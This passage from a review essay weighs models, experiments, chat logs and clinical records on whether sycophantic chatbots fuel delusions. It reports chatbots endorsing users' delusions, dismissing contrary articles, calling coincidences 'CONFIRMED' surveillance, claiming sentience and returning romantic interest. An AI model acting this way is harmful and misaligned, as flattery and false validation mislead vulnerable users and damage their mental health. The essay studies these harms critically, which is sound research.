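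"Correct" here means that chatbots' sycophancy rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the user assumes. The bound then limits the failure rate averaged over that spread to 1/99, or about 1%. The failure rate can be higher than this at some sycophancy rates if it is lower at others. Across sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, where Chandra and colleagues found an excess, the average can't exceed about 2.5%. With 10,000 simulated conversations per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is statistically significant. The finding that informed users remain vulnerable is sound, but the effect is small.

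But the limit depends on what the user assumes. Suppose a user thinks that the chatbot has one of ten possible sycophancy rates, all equally likely. The average failure rate still can't exceed 1/99, but the rate for a particular chatbot could be as high as 10%. The theorem's limit doesn't apply to the naive user, who has ruled out sycophancy from the start. In the model, warnings therefore help more than the main result suggests, provided that they give people a realistic idea of how often chatbots flatter. A notice saying that "AI can make mistakes" might not do that, because random mistakes and agreement call for different kinds of doubt.

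The model's percentages can't be turned into numbers of patients, because they come from settings that Chandra and colleagues chose as plausible, including a user who starts at 50% and discusses a single question for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues answer worries about small effects by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The point about scale is fair, but by the same reasoning an impartial chatbot that misled 0.8% of its users by bad luck would delude eight million people. The simulations establish the direction of the effect, which Chandra and colleagues say doesn't depend much on the settings.

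### From high confidence to a belief that stays put

A naive user who is 99% confident in a false belief does not yet have a delusion, because they still respond to contrary evidence. Twelve replies took this user from 50% to 99%, and twelve net replies in favour of the truth would bring them back. An impartial chatbot would take about 60 replies on average to do this. The model explains how someone becomes sure of something false, but not why they stay sure when the evidence changes.

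Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a model in which a belief can lock in. They write H for the natural logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so H is zero at 50% and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. In the simplest case, where the user has no leaning of their own, H changes at this rate:

rate of change of H = a × H − r × (eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ)

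The first term is the chatbot's influence, which pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user responds to flattery, so there is no loop if either is zero. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision with strength r.

As long as a is less than 2r, the pull is stronger and the belief fades. Above that threshold, 50% is no longer stable, and the belief settles on one side or the other. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The user ends up about 84% sure of one view at a = 1.5, and about 90% sure at a = 2. A user who leans towards the delusion is more likely to end up on that side.

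Steady evidence from outside can dislodge the belief, but only if it is strong enough to overcome the loop. In this example, the evidence needed to eliminate the delusional resting point is almost three times as strong at a = 2 as at a = 1.5. Weaker evidence only makes the user slightly less sure. If the evidence is strong enough to change the user's belief, the same loop then keeps the user on the correct side, even after the evidence stops. If the chatbot selects true evidence to suit the user, the selection strengthens the loop.

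This comes closer to the fixity of a delusion than anything in the model by Chandra and colleagues. But Ghosh and colleagues get it by assuming that beliefs fade without support and that the chatbot's push grows with the user's conviction, and they have no data to estimate either effect. They also use one number for both how much a user enjoys praise and how aware the user is that the chatbot is sycophantic, though a user could easily enjoy the flattery without believing it.

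The belief also stays locked in only while the user keeps talking to the chatbot. If the user stopped, a would drop to zero and the belief would fade on its own. The model therefore fits patients whose delusions persist in hospital less well than it fits previously healthy people who recover once they stop using the chatbot.

### Two language models and a missed lunch

To test whether a chatbot would respond to a suspicious user by becoming more suspicious itself, which equations can't show, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One copy played a user with a given level of paranoia, and the other played the chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions about it. Every conversation began with the user saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether it was deliberate.

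The researchers ran 300 of these ten-turn conversations, ten for each pairing of personas. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated how much paranoia each message expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. They then tested whether the paranoia in one party's message predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each party's own earlier paranoia. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

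Only the second of those numbers is evidence about chatbots, and neither tells us much about people. Language models produce text that fits what came before, so a model playing a paranoid user may write more paranoid replies simply because the conversation is already paranoid. The same model also did the rating, so any quirk in how it expresses suspicion could affect all three roles. Some of the chatbots were also instructed to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated users limits what the study can show about human thinking. They present it as a proof of concept, and it does show that the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations.

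### Who influences whom in real conversations

Mehta and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 real users, all of whom had shown delusional thinking in their chats. The logs contained 390,447 messages. Many of the users believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it so. Others had developed pseudoscientific theories, often with mystical themes and a grand role for themselves. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the same logs and found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

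The model predicts whether each new message will endorse a delusion. It starts from a baseline for each speaker and adds the influence of earlier delusional messages, the speaker's own and the other party's. This influence builds up when such messages come close together and fades with every turn. The researchers compared the full model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The full model fitted far better (χ² = 3,008 with 3 degrees of freedom), so the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next, even after allowing for what the users had written before.

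According to the abstract, users influence chatbots strongly, but for less time than chatbots influence users. The difference is smaller than this suggests. In the model, influence fades once before it reaches the next message, so the effect a reader would notice is weaker than the reported initial strength. The fitted averages imply the following effects of a single delusional message, shown with the average influence along each path across all conversations.

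| Influence | Odds that the next message is delusional | Odds for the message after that | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.2 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | × 1.8 | × 1.1 | 0.25 |
| User on self | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | 1.08 |

The users' influence on the chatbots is also very uncertain. Its initial strength is estimated at 2.57 in log-odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. Mehta and colleagues write that all four influences were significant, with intervals that exclude zero, but this interval includes zero. The influence seems to have varied enormously between participants, and 19 people are too few to estimate its average precisely. The chatbots' influence on users is much better established, with an estimate of 1.27 and an interval from 0.98 to 1.55.

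The largest influence was that of the chatbots' past messages on their later ones. A chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it, and for about a quarter of all messages this raised the odds of another endorsement at least sevenfold. The users' own past messages had such a large effect only 2.8% of the time. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

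This differs from the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which each reply depends only on what the user has just said. If the user says "maybe I was wrong about this", that chatbot agrees with the doubt as readily as it agreed with the belief, which gives the user a chance to recover. A chatbot that sticks to its earlier messages would remove much of that chance. However, Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to back down too quickly when users challenge them. Both could be true if chatbots abandon their earlier position after an outright challenge but not after a passing doubt, though none of these studies has tested that.

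The fitted averages also give a rough estimate of how much the chatbot affects a user whose recent messages have all endorsed a delusion. If the chatbot has endorsed it in every reply as well, the model gives a 74% chance that the user's next message will do the same. If the chatbot has never endorsed it, the chance is 53%. The chatbot makes a clear difference, but these figures suggest that the user's own earlier messages would sustain the delusion for some time without it.

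None of this proves that the chatbots' delusional messages caused the users' delusional messages. A long discussion of one theory will contain many delusional messages from both sides, so what looks like influence in a model may come from the shared topic. The apparent influence of chatbots on their own later messages is especially open to this explanation. Every participant had shown delusional thinking, so the data can't show how the same replies affect people who don't develop delusions. The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, which leaves out anything the user or the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations.

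Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots might turn harmless odd ideas into clinical delusions by increasing both preoccupation and conviction. They cite earlier research in which 11% of healthy adults scored above the average psychotic patient for delusional ideas, but preoccupation, conviction and distress set the patients apart. Their model tracks how often someone brings up an idea, which is relevant to preoccupation but much less so to conviction.

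### Adding a fault in how the user weighs evidence

The model by Chandra and colleagues, like the one by Batista and Griffiths, biases only the evidence. It leaves the user's inference intact, unlike the theories of psychosis. This makes it a good candidate for explaining cases in previously healthy people, but it predicts too many of them. Something protects most users of agreeable chatbots, perhaps their prior beliefs, other people's opinions or a reasonable suspicion of flattery.

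Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of theory in a model fitted to patients, so what follows is inference from the settings that Chandra and colleagues used. A user who gives each reply twice the weight it deserves would multiply the odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and would pass 99% confidence after only six more replies for a claim than against it. Even an impartial chatbot would then mislead this user up to 9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a user who weighs evidence correctly. But six net replies in the other direction would return the user to their starting point. Overweighting evidence therefore makes beliefs volatile, which resembles the early stage of psychosis more than an established delusion.

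An overly firm prior has the opposite effect. If each reply multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the user needs 49 net replies to pass 99% confidence, so a chatbot would have great difficulty instilling the false belief. But someone who already holds it at odds of 130 to 1 would need about 255 replies from an impartial chatbot to return to 50%, instead of 60. A person who went from overweighting evidence to underweighting it, as some accounts of psychosis propose, would pick up the belief quickly and lose it slowly.

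A different fault might matter more with chatbots. The patients in the experiment by Haarsma and colleagues failed to adjust their learning to the reliability of the evidence. The informed user stays safe by making this adjustment, giving the chatbot's agreement less weight as evidence of sycophancy grows. Someone who couldn't do this might know that chatbots flatter people, as Ms. A probably did, and still update like the naive user. If so, warnings would help such people less than they help others, and reducing sycophancy would matter more.

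## Experiments on agreement and certainty

The naive user in these simulations treats a chatbot's selective replies as a fair sample of the evidence. Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people make the same mistake, using a chatbot that gives examples rather than opinions. They first worked out what should happen to a rational person who doesn't realise that the examples depend on that person's own guess.

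### Why users grow surer but no wiser

Suppose a user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*. Batista and Griffiths assume that the user names each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and takes its next example, d₁, from the world. After enough such examples, the user favours the hypothesis that best predicts them. If the user is considering the true hypothesis, its probability approaches 1.

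A sycophantic chatbot instead produces an example of the kind that h\* predicts. The user takes it for a fair example and applies Bayes' theorem:

new belief in h = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁)

Here p(d₁) is how likely the user thought this example was, averaged over all their hypotheses. To find the average new belief across many such users, we multiply the new belief by how often each example turns up, then add the results. Users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot draws its examples from the hypotheses they name. Each example therefore turns up exactly as often as users expected, which is p(d₁), and the two terms cancel:

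average new belief in h = sum over all d₁ of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief is the same after the conversation as before it. For example, 1,000 users might be trying to tell whether an urn holds 80% red beads or 80% blue ones. Each is 70% sure of red, so 700 of them say "red" to the chatbot and 300 say "blue". The chatbot shows each user a bead from an imaginary urn of the kind they named. About 620 users see a red bead, which raises their belief in the red urn to 90%, and 380 see a blue bead, which lowers it to 37%. The average is still 70%. After many rounds, about 700 users are almost certain of red and about 300 are almost certain of blue, whatever the real urn contains.

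These users cannot detect the problem from the beads alone. They expect a red bead 62% of the time and get one 62% of the time, so their prediction errors average zero. If the real urn were mostly blue, an impartial chatbot would show them red only 20% of the time, and the errors would soon push their beliefs toward blue.

The result depends on users sometimes naming a hypothesis they think less likely. If all 1,000 users named the one they thought more likely, the average belief in red would rise to about 80% after one bead. The chatbot would then push all the users towards the hypothesis they already favoured, whether or not it was true.

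### A guessing game with three numbers

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people recruited online that a hidden rule governed sequences of three numbers, and gave them 2-4-6 as the first example. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received a new sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 tends to prompt narrower guesses such as "increases by 2".

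Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, so the groups differed mainly in how the chatbot chose among valid examples. If someone had guessed "increases by 2", the chatbot might confirm the guess with 8-10-12 in one group or contradict it with 2-8-14 in another. A third group got random even numbers from a fixed list. In the default group, the chatbot ran the game without instructions on which sequences to pick.

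| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In an equivalence test, their effects on confidence differed by less than a medium-sized amount. For a fifth group, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

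The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Batista and Griffiths planned to compare discovery under confirming and contradicting examples, but the difference was not significant (p = .143). Discovery was significantly lower with the default chatbot than with contradicting examples only on a one-sided test (p = .043). It was also much lower with the default chatbot than with random examples, but that finding was exploratory. In the random group, 16.1% dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. Counting every dropout as a failure would narrow the gap in discovery but not close it.

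Random examples worked better than examples chosen to contradict people, which is a little surprising. This may be because 2-8-14 refutes "increases by 2" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", so a participant could revise the rule only slightly. Random even numbers would break many such rules at once.

In terms of the update rule, most of the difference between the random and confirming groups seems to arise because the random group developed doubts that the confirming group did not. The two groups ended 66 points apart in confidence, and the random group's 57-point drop accounts for most of that gap. The confirming group gained less than 10 points, but it may not have had much room to rise, since all groups began with the same sequence and the random group must have averaged at least 57 at the start to fall so far. The prediction errors are inferred, because nobody asked participants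 which sequence they expected next.

The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, and people have little reason to care about a rule for three numbers. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that deeply held beliefs could be harder to change, or more vulnerable if chatbots avoid giving offence on sensitive topics.

### Facts change beliefs more than flattery does

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political issues such as gun control and abortion with chatbots in three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their view of gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated their view, challenged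 it, or had no special instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other political issues.

Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. That would matter for grandiose delusions, which involve a person's view of their own abilities.

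The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated one-sided facts from validation, which sycophantic replies usually combine. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. This result would be expected if evidence changes beliefs through one kind of prediction error and praise keeps people talking through another, although enjoyment is at best a rough measure of reward prediction errors.

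These effects come from chatbots instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that even the instructed ones shifted them only sometimes.

### When an agreeable chatbot makes people less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much broader experiment, and its main result went against what most researchers expected. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

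The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet it drew people away from their leanings, shrinking the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

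Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the 38% of considerations that went against their leaning. Someone who leans towards giving money away has probably thought of the reasons to do so but overlooked some reasons not to. In the update rule, an unfamiliar objection produces much more prediction error than a familiar argument, so a few objections can outweigh many endorsements. This may also explain why the default chatbot did so badly in the number game, where participants had to rely on its examples and it apparently offered few that broke their rule.

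The experiment also has the measure closest to precision in this literature. After participants chose an amount to give, such as $1, the researchers asked how certain they were that the best amount was within 10 cents of it. The ordinary chatbot raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks without one. Some of the increase was justified, because errors in the tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors less, as we would expect if it produced unearned certainty, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Even with the ordinary chatbot, people became more certain of their opinions while those opinions became more moderate.

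It is doubtful that any of this applies to delusions, because few people are attached to a view about how to split $3, and a three-minute chat is too short for a spiral to develop. However, the result does count against the idea that any sycophantic chatbot will push any user towards an extreme.

### Being in the right

Conflicts with other people are closer to what users bring to a chatbot late at night. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the writer of a post about a dispute, taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their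 own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and 1.03 in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so they left out evidence as well as giving approval.

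Each experiment compared approval with disapproval, so the results can't show how much approval added and how much disapproval took away. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. That finding suggests that users do treat a missing objection as evidence in their favour, which matters for the update rule.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove approving language from its replies. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so this result doesn't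 directly contradict that of Cheng and colleagues. But much of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from criticism making people humbler.

### Trusting the source, and noticing the flattery

If people weigh a reply by how reliable its source seems, they should be less swayed by a source they trust less. In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgement. So either the trust ratings don't measure how much weight people actually give a reply, or the difference in trust was too small to matter.

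Participants who thought the adviser more objective were swayed more by its approval (β = 0.72 for feeling in the right). The direction of cause is unclear, because someone who has just heard that they were right may conclude that the adviser is fair-minded. Consistent with this, Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The man with the physics idea misjudged his friend in the same way.

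Suspicion protects the informed user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, but real people may not become suspicious unless something prompts them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used two chatbots, one that endorsed the student's misunderstandings and one that corrected them. A hidden model identified the misunderstandings before the chatbot replied.

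Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the endorsing chatbot and did significantly worse on the task. They relied on its unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other chatbot, but they rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The sample is small and the endorsing chatbot was designed to be extreme. But most students didn't come to suspect the chatbot even though the program gave them feedback when a repair failed, which most delusional ideas don't provide.

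People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). Perhaps the students in the machine-learning task could spot flattery but had no reason to look for it while they were trying to fix a program. Their chatbot also agreed with their mistakes without lavish praise, which is probably harder to spot.

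Recognising flattery might not put people off. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

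### Three weeks of agreement

Both the update rule and the simulations imply that certainty builds up, but a single conversation can't show whether it does. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had none. The conversations covered personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical approval could do harm.

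Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. They also did not come to rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person (d = 0.06, p = .26), whereas Rathje and colleagues found such an increase after brief political conversations.

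This result is evidence against a general rise in certainty among users of agreeable chatbots. It is weaker evidence about a single belief that someone returns to every night, because participants picked from 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. The effect of hearing the same idea echoed ten times therefore could not build up across days, and the model of a delusional spiral depends on that kind of repetition.

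Participants did come to feel more understood by the chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with others as before. In a separate single-conversation study of 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take more effort (d = 0.18). These effects are small, but they suggest another way agreement could reduce contrary evidence, since a user who feels that a matter is settled may never raise it with a friend who would have objected.

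### From certainty to delusion

All these experiments recruited students or members of the general public. No known experiment has randomly assigned people prone to psychosis to chatbots that differ in sycophancy, and it is hard to predict how they would respond from the results in other people. Judging from the age-guessing experiment by Scheunemann and colleagues, replies that only repeat a belief might entrench it less in people prone to psychosis than in others, while replies that extend the belief might sway them more.

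The outcome measures also don't establish delusion. Participants rated their certainty soon after a conversation, and a high rating doesn't mean that a belief will last or resist evidence. In the number game, two random sequences cut people's confidence by an average of 57 points. However, those people had not first been told for several rounds that they were right, and the people who had been told this did not see the same random sequences.

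## What chat logs and patient records show

To study people who already have delusions, researchers have used chat logs that users donated or companies stored, and doctors' notes about patients. Nobody controlled how the chatbots replied, so this evidence shows what happened more clearly than what caused it.

### What chatbots write to people with delusions

The 19 chat logs that Mehta and colleagues modelled came from people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. Jared Moore and colleagues describe how they gathered and coded the logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and almost half the messages come from two people's logs. Where the model is known, it was usually GPT-4o. One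 user came to believe they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot dismissing evidence against the user's belief. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored every message on each code from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. Averaged across participants, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion.

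The figure for sycophancy overstates the problem. One of its six codes covers messages that restate what the user has just said, and 36.3% of chatbot messages matched it. Therapists also do this, and restating a belief isn't the same as endorsing it, although a user may hear it as support. Gemini also found too many matches. In 280 randomly chosen messages, it reported 49, while the majority of human raters found 25. It did better on delusions. Mehta and colleagues report that human raters confirmed 75% of the chatbot messages it had marked as endorsing a delusion, and 67% of the user messages.

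Even with these errors, the logs are strong evidence that chatbots agreed with these users' delusions and often expanded them, which is the first step of the proposed mechanism. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the data can't show whether chatbots agree more with people who have delusions than with other people.

In one log, a user who believed that AI was sentient looked for articles and accounts from other people that suggested otherwise, and brought them to the chatbot. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Under the update rule, the articles should have produced a prediction error against the belief, but the chatbot gave the user a reason to assign them almost no precision. ChatGPT did much the same with the doctors of the man who had taken psilocybin.

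In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs. The rating was mild if Claude let a wrong statistic pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusional belief or gave fabricated information.

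About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) was rated severe. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude risked distorting beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare. This fits the simulations in which a chatbot that never made anything up could still mislead people. The most common subject was what someone else thought or felt, which suggests that much of this was closer to everyday misjudgement than to psychosis. In a more clinically worrying group of conversations, however, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of coordinated surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

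### What keeps the conversation going

A belief can build up over hundreds of replies only if the user continues the conversation. Moore and colleagues tested which kinds of message were associated with longer conversations. They predicted how much of the conversation remained after each message, adjusting for the message's position. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest was over 50% longer.

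The result shows that declarations of love are more common in long conversations, but the method can't show whether affection prolongs them. Once the analysis allows for a message's position in the conversation, the number of remaining messages mostly reflects the total length. Halfway through, for example, ten messages remain in a conversation of 20 and a hundred in one of 200. The association may arise because people who already feel attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

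After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Users expressed fewer delusions than usual at these moments. This pattern is consistent with the idea that warmth mainly acts as a reward that keeps people in the conversation, while other replies change their beliefs. However, a claim to be sentient is also a false statement, so a reply that makes one could both reward the user and change their beliefs.

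Ratings from Claude users also suggest that people enjoy such replies. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Like the enjoyment ratings in the experiments, a thumbs-up is only a rough guide to reward prediction errors.

### Whether users treat agreement as evidence

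In the mechanism's central step, a user counts the chatbot's agreement as evidence and becomes more certain. Sharma and colleagues come closest to observing this. In most of the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, users sought validation, received it and built on it. They rarely tested their ideas against reality, and the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

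Seeking validation and testing an idea are harder to tell apart than these categories suggest. Some users who feared surveillance asked Claude, "am I crazy?", which is literally a request for a reality check. If they wanted an honest answer and took Claude's reply as one, they made the same mistake as the naive user in the simulations. If they only wanted reassurance, the reply may have changed their belief less.

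Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. Some users wrote that Claude had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation. But these signs don't show how sure the users were beforehand, so they don't distinguish a new belief from an old one expressed more openly.

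These findings also depend on how a Claude model rated the conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could rate every severe conversation as moderate and all of those ratings would count as within one level.

The logs of the 19 users don't measure conviction either, but they do show how readily chatbots followed their users. In the earlier version of the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, the confidence interval for this influence included zero. The newer version gives a much more certain estimate of 5.68 in log-odds, with an interval from 4.35 to 7.01. Allowing for how fast the influence fades, one delusional message from a user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional by about 3.5, compared with 1.8 in the earlier version. The estimate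 of the chatbots' influence on users is almost the same in both versions.

### How common the problem is

The most quoted estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues calculate that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the 0.07% amounts to about half a million people.

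OpenAI wrote descriptions of signs of psychosis or mania, had clinicians review its definitions, and used them to search for matching conversations. It warned that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that its estimates might change substantially. Even a small error rate matters when the signs are this rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a figure of 0.05%. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or mania.

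Hospital records cover far fewer people than chat logs, but a clinician has examined each patient. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched psychiatric notes from the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Fortune (2026), they screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search also covered misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common possible harm was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

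The largest clinical study so far appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that it covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. This left 73 patients. The raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use, and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

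| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Danish psychiatric patients possibly harmed by chatbot use | about 0.07% |
| Psychiatric News | Vanderbilt patients rated as having AI psychosis | 0.013% |

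The first three figures are shares of different things (users, conversations and patients), so their similarity is a coincidence. Only 11 of the 38 Danish patients had worsening delusions, or about 0.02% of those screened.

Both hospital studies probably missed cases, since searching patients' notes for ChatGPT finds only the use that someone wrote down. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Danish notes describing possible harm from chatbots have clearly become more common, but more people now use chatbots and more clinicians know to ask about them. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, recalls expecting a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came.

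The dates of the Vanderbilt cases offer a weak test of whether sycophancy matters. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. If cases had occurred at a steady rate throughout the study, about 16 would have fallen in that period. Sycophancy could have contributed to the excess, but growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness could also account for it.

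### Why first episodes stand out

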